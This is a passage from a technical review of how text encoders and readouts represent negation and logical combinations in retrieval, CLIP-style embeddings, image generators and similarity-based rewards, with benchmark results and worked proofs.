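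Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at why in *LogiCoL*. They compared the scores that pairs of queries gave to documents, using an encoder with ordinary contrastive training on QUEST. One pair had the forms "A and B" and "A not B", as in "films set in Libya and Tunisia" and "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". No film belongs in both sets of results, yet the two queries' scores had a correlation of 0.88. If the queries instead scored documents as a + b and a − b, with a and b independent and equally variable, the correlation would be zero. For a pair with three conditions, where the second query negated the last one, the correlation was 0.64. These figures are for individual pairs of queries, not averages over the dataset.

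Shen and colleagues conclude that ordinary contrastive training leads an encoder to treat every operator as "or". With the encoder E5-base-v2, the top 100 results contained 22.9% of the correct documents for intersections, 18.9% for queries with a negation and only 13.9% for unions. The low figure for unions seems to contradict their conclusion, but recall at a fixed cutoff is a poor way to compare operators. A union usually has more correct documents than an intersection, so a smaller share of them fits into the top 100.

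In *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) reran QUEST with a measure that accounts for the number of correct documents. Most systems then did comparatively well on queries with a single condition or with "or", and worse on queries with "and" or "but not". Scores also fell as queries gained conditions. GritLM-7B, the best dual encoder on NevIR, scored about 0.35 with one condition and 0.13 with three.

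A system can do well on QUEST by recognizing topics, because Wikipedia articles contain many clues about their topics. To remove these clues, Degenhart and colleagues built LIMIT+ from the existing LIMIT dataset. Its documents describe 50,000 invented people by listing things they like. Each LIMIT query names one thing, while most LIMIT+ queries combine two or three, as in "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" The table shows the share of correct documents in the top 100.

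| System | Type | QUEST | LIMIT | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 19.7% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 29.4% | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 41.9% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | One vector per text | 38.4% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| LogiCoL | One vector per text, trained on set operations | 41.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Degenhart and colleagues take the collapse on LIMIT+ as evidence that progress on QUEST came partly from semantic clues rather than from satisfying the conditions. That is reasonable, but we can learn little about operators from the collapse, because the single-vector encoders had already failed on LIMIT, where every query has one condition, and combining conditions made almost no further difference. The effect of combining conditions is visible only in the systems that could handle a single condition, such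 as GTE-ModernColBERT, which lost about 20 percentage points.

BM25's high score doesn't show that it applies the exclusion in "but not" either. It matches words, and this measure doesn't directly penalize a system for also returning people who like the Rams, as long as the right people are in the top 100.

Language models that read a query together with each document did far better. GPT-Oss-120B scored 0.97 out of 1 at putting correct documents in the top five on LIMIT+, although the researchers had made sure the candidates included every correct document. A cross-encoder called MonoT5 scored 0.03. A random order would average at least 0.27, so MonoT5's result probably reflects a mismatch with the task and isn't good evidence against cross-encoders in general.

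*MultiConIR* (2025) examines longer lists of conditions, which are closer to a full specification. Models had to rank a text that met k of a query's ten conditions above one that met k − 1, and they became less reliable as k increased. Averaging within the text could contribute to this, since one condition out of nine takes up a smaller part of an embedding than one out of two. But models that process the query and text together also got worse, so the single vector can't be the whole cause. For a specification with ten rules, a reply that follows nine and breaks the tenth may be both the hardest case to detect and the most important.

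### How many combinations one vector can select

LIMIT itself comes from Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, who asked whether a vector of fixed length can express every combination at all. Suppose that a collection has n documents, and that for every possible set of k documents some query should return exactly that set. Each correct document must also score at least 2γ higher than each incorrect one, so that small errors don't change the result. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

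d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T.
2. The first query must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the second must score j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two requirements gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.
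3. All the vectors have length 1, so v_i and v_j are at most 2 apart. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. Common encoders have between several hundred and about 4,000 dimensions. Weller and colleagues argue that search systems will reach this limit as users combine more conditions, since "and" and "or" can connect otherwise unrelated documents.

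The LIMIT dataset tests this with 1,000 simple queries, such as "Who likes apples?". Each query has two correct documents, and together the queries cover nearly all 1,035 pairs that 46 documents can form. Strong encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in the top 100 of 50,000. When the search covered only the 46 relevant documents, the best encoder still placed less than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents and every query in one prompt.

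The theorem doesn't explain these failures. For pairs from 46 documents, its bound is only three dimensions, and 12 were enough when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text. The encoders that failed had 1,024 or more. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) likewise notes that the theorem doesn't show that LIMIT's own combinations need a large dimension.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, worked out how many dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of k documents from a collection of n. If the score gap can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, so five are enough for every pair. For the largest possible gap, the required number grows in proportion to k log(n/k), which increases only slowly with the size of the collection. Weller and colleagues had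 extrapolated that 4,096 dimensions would fail for pairs beyond about 250 million documents. That estimate reflects the limits of their training method, not of the embedding space, and Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in far fewer dimensions with a different training loss.

However, the largest possible gap shrinks as the sets grow. In their setting, the best γ is about 1/(2√k) for sets of k items, or 0.16 for sets of ten and 0.05 for sets of 100, regardless of the number of dimensions. Selecting many items at once by similarity therefore leaves less room for error.

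### What the bound means for a trained readout

The theorem applies most directly to a readout that selects things by similarity. In MANCELLE-3B, the specification acts as the query and the 844 control units as the documents. For every set of ten units to be selectable with γ = 0.1, the bound requires 22 dimensions. The encoder has 768, so the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble, although it doesn't guarantee success.

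A trained linear readout has a related limit. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) shows that a linear layer with fewer inputs than on/off outputs can't produce every combination of outputs. Suppose a readout receives two numbers, x and y, and has three outputs. The first is on when x is positive, the second when y is positive and the third when x + y is positive. The third must be on whenever the first two are, so no specification can turn on only the first two. Only six of the eight combinations are possible.

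How much this matters depends on the width of the readout's narrowest layer. By a standard count, 844 switches that depend on 768 numbers can take nearly every combination, as long as their weights have no special pattern. If they depended on only 32 numbers, almost every combination would be impossible. Developers should therefore check the width of each layer as well as the length of the embedding.

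A nonlinear readout, such as a hypernetwork, doesn't have to compare the embedding with fixed vectors, so neither limit applies in this form. It only needs embeddings far enough apart to tell one specification from another. A 768-dimensional space can hold more than 10^500 vectors of length 1 that are all at least 0.2 apart. So if an encoder gives "brief and formal" and "brief or formal" nearly the same embedding, the cause is how it learned to use the space rather than a lack of room.

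Learning appears to be the harder problem. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of 20 search datasets fixed and directly calculated a good vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. Encoders that had to produce the query vector from text rarely exceeded 50%, even after further training. Better training might narrow the gap, since the researchers tried only a few encoders and one training setup.

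They also constructed a task that a small network can solve perfectly but that a broad class of training methods can't learn in a reasonable time. The correct documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so adding one keyword can change the answer completely, much as "not" does in a rule. The task is artificial, and a method that examines individual examples can solve it quickly, so it shows only that ordinary training can fail to find a good encoder even when one exists.

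After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered every training query correctly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries, although training had included all 46 relevant documents. The new queries asked for unfamiliar attributes and unfamiliar pairs of those documents. A readout could likewise handle every specification in its training data and fail on a new combination of familiar rules, so a developer has to test combinations that were not in that data.

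## Telling missing information from unused information

When a readout ignores a "not" or confuses two roles, the embedding may lack the distinction, or it may contain the distinction in a form that the readout doesn't use. In the first case, the developer has to change the encoder or give the readout more than one vector. In the second, a better readout can fix the problem, usually with much less effort.

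Strictly speaking, an encoder loses a distinction only when it gives two texts exactly the same vector, as the averaging encoder did with "assistant defers to doctor" and its reversal. Contextual encoders nearly always give different texts at least slightly different vectors, and a complex enough readout could memorize which vector belongs to which text. In practice, "missing" means that no readout of reasonable size, trained on a reasonable number of examples, recovers the distinction in texts it hasn't seen. One readout that works on new texts is enough to show that the information is there, but a failed readout doesn't show that it is missing, because a different readout might recover it.

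### Rebuilding captions from their vectors

The most direct test for lost information is to turn the embedding back into text. Kamath and colleagues tried this with five encoders. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a decoder, based on the language model T5-large, on about three million web captions to reproduce each caption from its embedding alone. They tested it on 18,100 short captions, from "a cat" to "an orange cat to the left of a dog", and counted only exact reconstructions as correct. They combined nouns at random, so the decoder could not guess a caption like "a crab lifting a rhino" from the captions it was trained on.

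The table shows exact reconstructions for three of the encoders. The second is a version of CLIP whose text encoder started as RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary text. SBERT is the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2.

| Type of caption | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | CLIP with RoBERTa | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 81.8% | 17.0% | 91.8% |
| a cat yawning | 71.6% | 30.0% | 78.4% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 37.2% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
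| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6% | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| a cat on the right and a dog on the left | 0.6% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| a cat that is not yawning | 7.8% | 58.4% | 19.4% |
| a cat that is not to the left of a dog | 0.4% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The length of the vector doesn't explain the low scores. Kamath and colleagues also trained an encoder to compress captions into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder rebuilt 92.9% of them. On the same captions, CLIP averaged 28.5% and SBERT 41.6%. These averages leave out captions with negations or numbers, so they don't show that this encoder would have preserved a "not".

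The decoder causes some of the failures. It rebuilt plain captions like "a cat" from CLIP's vectors only 33.0% of the time, far less often than captions like "an orange cat", even though the plain caption contains less information. It tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". It had learned the style of web captions, which also rarely contain negations. But a decoder trained in the same way recovered "not yawning" from the RoBERTa version of CLIP 58.4% of the time, so this kind of decoder can write a negated caption when the negation is easy to read from the vector. The differences between encoders are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

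Kamath and colleagues also compared caption recovery with performance on pictures. For each pair of photographs, they wrote two captions that differed in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". When the decoder failed to rebuild at least one of the two captions, CLIP failed to pick the right picture for both captions 96% of the time. When the decoder rebuilt both, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. They conclude that recoverable text is necessary but not sufficient for good matching. In that 59% of cases, the text embedding contained the distinction but the final score didn't reflect it, possibly because of the image encoder.

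### Does the geometry force the loss?

If a single space could not represent these distinctions at all, better training would not help. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) try to prove that this limit applies to spaces like CLIP's, where every picture and text is a vector of length 1 and cosine similarity is the only measure of a match. They assume a simplified world with a limited number of distinct objects, each with one typical picture and one text. The space should represent what a picture contains, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations and negation. They claim that a space that meets the first requirement can't meet any of the others.

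For attributes, the argument has three steps:

1. A picture of two objects should be similar to both and dissimilar to everything else. The vector that maximizes its similarity to the two objects, minus its similarity to all others, is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1.
2. Giving an object an attribute moves its vector slightly toward that attribute. For example, a red car becomes (1 − δ) car + p red, where δ is small.
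3. A picture of a red car and a black ball is therefore proportional to (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p red + q black. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so the space can't tell the two pictures apart.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat the arithmetic of the averaging encoder. Step 1 is the weak point because it is stricter than the requirement it comes from. That requirement is a set of inequalities, such as that a picture of a car and a ball has to be more similar to "car" than to "penguin". Many vectors other than an exact sum satisfy this.

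A counterexample needs one extra direction. Let s be the sum in step 3, rescaled to length 1, and let w be a direction at right angles to all the object and color vectors. Then set

red car and black ball = 0.995 s + 0.1 w

black car and red ball = 0.995 s − 0.1 w

Both vectors have length 1. Their similarity to every object is 0.995 times what it was, so all the inequalities still hold. But their similarity to each other is now 0.98. If the two captions get the same vectors as their pictures, each picture has a similarity of 1 to the right caption and 0.98 to the wrong one. The vectors therefore encode both the objects and their colors.

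Kang and colleagues simulated deviations from the exact sum by adding random noise, and found that the two arrangements kept a similarity of about 1. But they require only that the similarity be below 1, and random noise is weak evidence about a direction that training could single out.

The proof for negation has the same gap. It again picks the best position according to a chosen objective, which places "not x" exactly opposite x. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures fit both denials. A shared direction u for denial, at right angles to all the objects, avoids this:

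not x = (u − x) / √2

When ten objects are spread evenly, any two have a similarity of −0.11. "Not chair" then has a similarity of −0.71 to "chair", 0.08 to "penguin" and 0.44 to "not penguin". These values satisfy every requirement Kang and colleagues set for negation.

Their argument does hold for any space that represents a scene purely as the sum of its parts. Other spaces involve a trade-off. Raising the weight of w from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the similarity between the two arrangements from 0.98 to 0.5, but it would also reduce each picture's similarity to the objects in it by about 13%. Contrastive training that seldom includes swapped captions does little to favor the higher weight.

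### Information that similarity leaves unused

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a frozen encoder's embeddings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, used probes to look for binding in CLIP. Their captions had the form "blue cylinder and red cube", and a separate probe for each shape predicted its color from eight options. On combinations that were not in the training data, the probes were 100% accurate for captions and 96% accurate for pictures. Yet CLIP itself picked the right caption over one with the colors swapped only 58% of the time.

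Random guessing among eight colors gives 12%, but this is too low a baseline. An encoder could record both colors without recording which shape has which. The two shapes have the same color one time in eight, and otherwise a probe would have to guess between two colors, so it could reach

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 ≈ 56%

The 100% is well above 56%, so CLIP's text embeddings do contain binding information. As a bag-of-words control, the researchers also trained encoders only to list the colors present. Probes on these encoders reached 85% for text and 66% for pictures. Both exceed 56%, so the encoders apparently kept some information about the arrangement, although nothing in their training rewarded it.

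Koishigarina and colleagues then changed the readout. CLIP's usual score is the dot product of a picture's embedding v and a caption's embedding t. They inserted a trained matrix A:

score = v · (A t)

With both encoders frozen, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the colored shapes and from 50% to 94% on pictures of colored animals. The matrix only receives the finished embedding, so it can't restore anything that the text encoder has dropped. It corrects a mismatch between the two encoders. The directions from which the probes for shapes read color in the picture and text embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.20 before the correction and 0.75 afterward.

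These results are hard to reconcile with the recovery experiment unless the decoder missed information that was there. Both studies used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. In captions where word order mattered, the decoder often produced all the right words but then put them in the wrong order 55.5% of the time. The linear probes identified the colors of two animals almost without error. Their task was easier, because they only had to choose a color and had trained on captions with the same pattern, while the decoder had to produce every word after training on web captions. The probes' accuracy also stayed above 80% on longer captions with up to ten objects.

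Results on spatial relations conflict in a similar way. To check their theory, Kang and colleagues trained a small network to score pairs of finished CLIP embeddings. It reached 25.4% on What'sUp, a test of words like "left of" and "under" where guessing gives 25%. Koishigarina and colleagues raised CLIP's score on the same test from 31% to 54% using only the matrix A. They trained on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half, whereas Kang and colleagues trained on synthetic pictures, which made the transfer to What'sUp harder. Kang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the embeddings lack spatial information, because an unsuitable training set can make information look absent.

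Text-only encoders also contain information that similarity barely expresses. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026 on sentiment polarity, meaning whether a film review is positive or negative. On the main collection of reviews, linear probes were right 77.4% of the time with the oldest encoder and 91.3% with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. To see how far similarity reflects sentiment, Moghadasi calculated

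gap = average similarity of reviews with the same sentiment − average similarity of reviews with opposite sentiment

The gap was between 0.003 and 0.064 across all eleven encoders and two collections of reviews. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the direction that separates positive from negative reviews accounts for 4.3% of the variance of the embeddings, so on average it contributes the same share of the squared distance between two reviews.

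A small gap is weak evidence by itself, because the scale of the gaps varies between encoders, and even news topic, which similarity search handles well, produced gaps of only 0.02 to 0.08. The ranking results are stronger evidence. When Moghadasi ranked reviews by their similarity to a given review, Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.3 out of 100 at putting reviews with the same sentiment first, compared with about 50 for a random order. A small network trained on the frozen embeddings raised the score to 90.3.

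Sometimes the information shows up in neither test. With one of the 2026 encoders, probes for hate speech and offensive language did no better than always choosing the more common label, and the gaps were close to zero. Moghadasi treats the information as absent in these cases, which is the natural reading, although a nonlinear probe might have found something.

### Following "no" through CLIP

Sentiment is only loosely related to negation. "Superb" and "dreadful" are different words, so a probe can often tell two reviews apart without information about word order. In Moghadasi's test, a probe on averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, reached 74.7% accuracy, less than three points below the weakest of the eleven encoders.

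Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, studied negation directly. CLIP had to choose between sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes" for a picture, and was right about 69% of the time. To find where the text encoder carries the "no", they processed the sentence without it, but replaced the activation of one token at one layer with the corresponding activation from the negated sentence. They then measured

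share restored = change in score from this one replacement / change in score from negating the whole sentence

In the first few layers, almost all of the effect was at the word "no". At layer 4 it moved to the last two tokens of the sentence, and from layer 8 on it was concentrated in the final token, whose vector becomes the embedding. In these examples, the negation clearly reached the embedding.

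But these were only the 153 examples out of 490 that CLIP got right by a clear margin. The method divides by the effect of the negation, so it fails when that effect is small and can't show whether CLIP lost the information about "no" in the other examples. Two other findings suggest that CLIP's errors didn't come simply from missing the word. The parts of the network that attend to "no" did so just as strongly when CLIP was wrong as when it was right. When Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only pictures in which the object filled at least a tenth of the frame, accuracy rose to 85%, so some of the errors probably came from the image encoder.

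### What a successful probe leaves open

"There are no giraffes" mentions only one thing that could be absent, so a probe that separates it from "There are giraffes" may respond to the word "no" without representing what is negated. The classifier that Sammani and colleagues used to distinguish negated captions from their originals may do the same. Even the averaging encoder would pass such a test, because adding "not" moves the average toward the vector for "not" whatever else the sentence contains.

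A better test mentions two things and varies which one is negated:

| Text | Are doses forbidden? |
|---|---|
| Explain medicines but do not recommend doses. | Yes |
| Recommend doses but do not explain medicines. | No |
| Do not recommend doses but explain medicines. | Yes |
| Do not explain medicines but recommend doses. | No |

A probe has to predict the answer to the question in the second column from the embedding alone. All four texts contain the same seven words, so the averaging encoder gives them the same vector and no probe can score above 50%. The doses and the "not" each come first in one "yes" text and last in the other, so neither one's position is enough to determine the answer. The probe can succeed only if the embedding connects the "not" with the doses.

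The test needs many such sets, on topics other than medicines. Some topics should appear only in the test data, so that the probe can't memorize particular sentences. Koishigarina and colleagues' experiment with colors is a good model because it also kept whole combinations out of training. Kang and colleagues wrote captions of a suitable form, such as "A but not B" and "B but not A", to train a scoring network. Kuan and Lee found that audio encoders react only weakly when a different sound is negated. This is a reason to expect poor results, but they measured similarity, and a probe might do better.

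Together with a probe for the mere presence of "not" and a test of similarity, this test separates the main possibilities:

| Probe for the presence of "not" | Probe for what is negated | Similarity | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The negation is missing or hard to extract |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The embedding records the word but not what it applies to |
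| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The embedding contains the distinction, but similarity doesn't express it |

If the second probe fails, the developer should try a small nonlinear network and more training examples before concluding that the embedding lacks the information. Running the same test on the individual token vectors, before pooling, also helps. If a probe succeeds on those vectors but fails on the pooled one, the encoder captured the information and pooling discarded it. A readout that receives every token vector would then avoid the problem without a new encoder.

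Probes can also mislead in the other direction, because the actual readout may not use information that a probe can recover. Whether a trained readout uses it depends on how much the readout has to amplify the distinction and on whether doing so helps it fit its training data.

### What a trained readout has to learn

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. At a similarity of 0.95, the distance is √0.1, or about 0.316. Suppose "recommend doses" and "do not recommend doses" have this similarity, and the readout should give them opposite outputs of length 1. Those outputs are 2 apart, so the readout has to stretch the difference by a factor of 2 / 0.316, or about 6.3.

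| Similarity of the two embeddings | Distance between them | Stretch needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

A single linear layer can supply a factor of six, which is not unusual for a neural network. However, the readout must amplify the difference between an instruction and its negation without amplifying other differences. A paraphrase may lie further from the original than the negation does, yet the readout should give it nearly the same output as the original. The readout therefore has to amplify the particular direction in which "not" moves the embedding, and it will also amplify any other change in wording that moves the embedding in that direction. A shift of 0.05 in that direction would move the output by 0.32, about a sixth of the way from an instruction to its opposite.

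A linear readout can also fail to apply negation correctly, even when a linear probe detects it perfectly. If "not" adds the same vector to the embedding e of every instruction, it also changes the readout's output by the same amount every time. As with the averaged word vectors, one fixed change can't reverse instructions on different topics. The readout needs to multiply, for example by computing p(e) g(e), where g is the effect of the topic and p is 1 for an instruction and −1 for a prohibition. A nonlinear readout such as a hypernetwork can learn this. But a single p would reverse both halves of "Explain medicines but do not recommend doses", so for such rules the readout must also account for what the "not" applies to.

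The readout will learn any of this only if its training data require it. If the data contain "recommend doses" but never the prohibition, treating the two alike doesn't increase the training loss, and the usual penalties on large weights discourage the extra stretching. For example, CLIP scored 63% on ARO's relation test. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix raised this to 82% when trained with word-swapped captions, but scored 59% when trained without them. Part of the gain may come from learning which captions sound natural, a known shortcut on ARO. On the colored shapes, where swapped captions sound just as natural, the matrix reached 95% even without deliberately swapped captions, probably because those captions use so few words that an ordinary batch already contains close competitors.

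The training data also have to include the combinations that will be tested. In the main experiments, every pairing of a color and a shape appeared somewhere in training. When Koishigarina and colleagues used an existing dataset whose training pictures left out some pairings, such as brown cubes, the matrix scored 1.3% on the unseen pairings. After they reshuffled the same dataset so that every pairing appeared in training, it scored 94.3%. An earlier study that retrained CLIP itself reported only 0.25% on the unseen pairings. A readout that handles "do not recommend doses" correctly may therefore still fail on a prohibition whose topic appeared only in positive instructions during training.

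## Following a misreading into what the larger model does

A misreading matters only if it changes what the larger model does. Language models steered by encoded text have had little testing of this kind, but other systems also act on encoded text, including image generators, robots and agents that learn from a similarity score. When one of them does what its instruction forbids, there are three possible explanations, and a different experiment supports each:

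| Explanation | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misread the text | Replace only the encoder | Behavior improves |
| The readout never learned to use such text | Train only the readout on negated text | Behavior improves |
| The larger model can't comply | Ask for the same outcome in affirmative words | The model still fails |

### Image generators

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, passes the user's prompt through a text encoder. A second network then draws the picture, using attention over every token's vector. *NegT2IBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how often generators draw what a prompt rules out. Its 4,800 prompts contain up to two positive statements, such as "a red cup", and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup". The statements concern color, material, size, distance, direction or depth. Every object a prompt names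 must still appear, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

The researchers generated 211,200 pictures with eleven models and scored them with an object detector and other automatic measuring tools. Nine models did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Of the statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden.

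Color had the largest gap. On average, 85.0% of pictures were correct when the prompt asked for a color, but only 31.3% when it excluded one. The scoring rules for the two cases are opposites, so a generator that treated "a non-red cup" as "a red cup" would pass at most about 15% of the time, which means the negation had some effect. But a generator that ignored the whole phrase and picked one of the ten colors at random would pass far more often than 31.3%. Mentioning a color to exclude it probably made that color more likely. *NegT2IBench* has no prompts that leave the color out, so it can't confirm this.

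Combined conditions were harder still. When a prompt contained two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of its pictures right. In prompts that mixed both kinds, negated statements failed 1.3 to 2 times as often as positive ones.

The models encode text in different ways:

| Model | What encodes the prompt | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
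| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-Image | A separate vision-language model | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | The same language model that generates the picture | 55.2% | 54.8% |

A strong encoder isn't enough to make an image model follow negation, since Qwen-Image has one and still failed almost two thirds of the negated prompts. The table doesn't show that CLIP handles negation better than a language model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often fails to draw what a prompt asks for, which also makes it less likely to draw what a prompt forbids. The models also differ in size, training data and much else.

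Replacing only the encoder is a better test, but the two available results differ. *NegT2IBench* put NegationCLIP, which Park and colleagues had trained on negated captions, into Stable Diffusion 1.5. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, though the two versions also ran with different settings. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports a much larger gain in accuracy, from 32.6% to 45.65%, with another retrained encoder in the same generator. Each of its 2,000 prompts excludes a whole object or scene, as in "A dog playing a yellow ball while there is no man walking around". A picture passes if GPT-4o finds the wanted content in it but not the unwanted content.

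The drawing network was the same before and after that swap, so it could already comply with some of the prompts it had failed. Part of the gain may have come from drawing the wanted content more reliably, because the score requires that content to be present as well as the negated content to be absent. Swapping in an encoder trained on negation can also lower accuracy. It fell to 28.4% with ConCLIP, which gives nearly the same embedding to every negated caption.

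The gap between the two results may reflect what the prompts exclude, since leaving out a man is simpler than drawing a cup in any color but red. It may also reflect the drawing network's training on captions that rarely contain negations. If that training never required the network to distinguish "red" from "non-red", a clearer difference in the encoder's output may not help much. Sammani and colleagues add that CLIP's text encoder represents negation more clearly in its middle layers than in its last ones, so a generator that uses the final output may get a weaker signal than the middle layers contain.

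### Why generators have a negative prompt

Many image generators have a second text box for things that the picture should not contain. It works through a technique called classifier-free guidance. A generator of this type starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. It predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt c₀, and then exaggerates the difference:

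guided prediction = ε(c) + w [ε(c) − ε(c₀)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance strength. A negative prompt n replaces the empty one, so the formula pushes the picture toward c and away from n.

The user types "hat" in the negative prompt box, without "no". The encoder only has to represent a hat, and the minus sign in the formula negates it. If a negative prompt works, the drawing network can leave the object out, so a failure with "no hat" in the main prompt must have another cause. Reversing the control settings in MANCELLE-3B works on the same principle.

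With a separate negative prompt, the text encoder doesn't have to interpret negation, but the prompt applies to the whole picture and so can't bind a prohibition to one object. If a user wants "a red cup and a non-red plate" and puts "red" in the negative prompt, the guidance pushes the cup away from red as well.

*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the reversal into a readout instead. A hypernetwork receives the CLIP embedding of a prompt and generates a LoRA adapter for the image generator. It is trained so that a forbidden concept, such as "cat", produces an adapter that steers the picture toward something else, while other concepts produce an adapter close to zero. The encoder never has to represent a negation, because the word "cat" itself triggers the suppression. This design is close to Text-to-LoRA and would suit a fixed list of banned topics, but not a system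 that has to accept both "recommend doses" and "do not recommend doses", because training, rather than the text, determines whether a concept is suppressed.

### Rewards from similarity

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Writing a formula for the reward is often difficult, so some researchers compute it from a sentence. *GoalLadder* (2025) describes the usual method, in which CLIP embeds both the agent's camera image o and the description of the goal:

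reward(o) = cos(image embedding of o, text embedding of the goal)

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents this way and found that larger models gave more accurate rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that larger models did much better, but warned that the reward will be wrong wherever the model generalizes poorly from the text.

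A goal with "without" is a likely case. Suppose that a robot should leave "a table without a cup", and that the encoder gives these invented similarities:

| Goal | Bare table | Table with a cup | Advantage of the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table with a cup | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| A table without a cup | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The negation has reduced the cup's advantage by more than two thirds, but the agent still earns more by putting a cup on the table. If both outcomes are equally easy to reach, the best strategy is the same for both goals, because it depends only on which outcome scores higher. Training can therefore turn a slight preference for the wrong outcome into consistently wrong behavior. Multiplying all the rewards by ten or subtracting a constant wouldn't help, since neither changes the ranking.

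Real encoders make this error, as *Similarity Is Not Logic* showed with CLIP's rankings for "not A". *NegT2IBench* compared six similarity and preference scores with human judgments of generated pictures. It used a rank correlation that is 100 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to be reversed. For prompts with one positive statement, the six scores had correlations between 20.5 and 49.1. For prompts with one negated statement, all six correlations were lower, between −22.2 and 20.7. Each group had only 70 to 90 pictures, so each value is imprecise, but the drop in all six is hard to dismiss. Across all the prompts, using NegationCLIP instead of ordinary CLIP raised the correlation only from 13.1 to 16.6.

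The agent's abilities don't cause this error, because the reward is wrong before the agent acts. No trained readout is involved either. The encoder may have misread the text, or the embedding may contain the negation in a form that cosine similarity doesn't reflect.

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a similarity reward with a negated goal. Researchers have measured the wrong rankings, but it is still a prediction that such an agent would learn to put the cup on the table.

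Newer reward models are often generative. They take a video of the robot as input and output a score instead of comparing two embeddings, but they still make mistakes on ordinary goals. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the maximum score to a robot that was still holding a toy above a towel and had not clearly placed it there.

Negation can also cause errors in generative judges. *NegT2IBench* asked vision-language models paired questions about the same pictures, such as "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?" A consistent judge would always give opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the negated statements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. Asking the affirmative question and reversing the answer in code is safer.

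### Robots that do what they were told not to do

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Most of these models process the instruction inside a larger vision-language model rather than in a separate text encoder, so they are more informative about training and the ability to comply than about misreading by an encoder.

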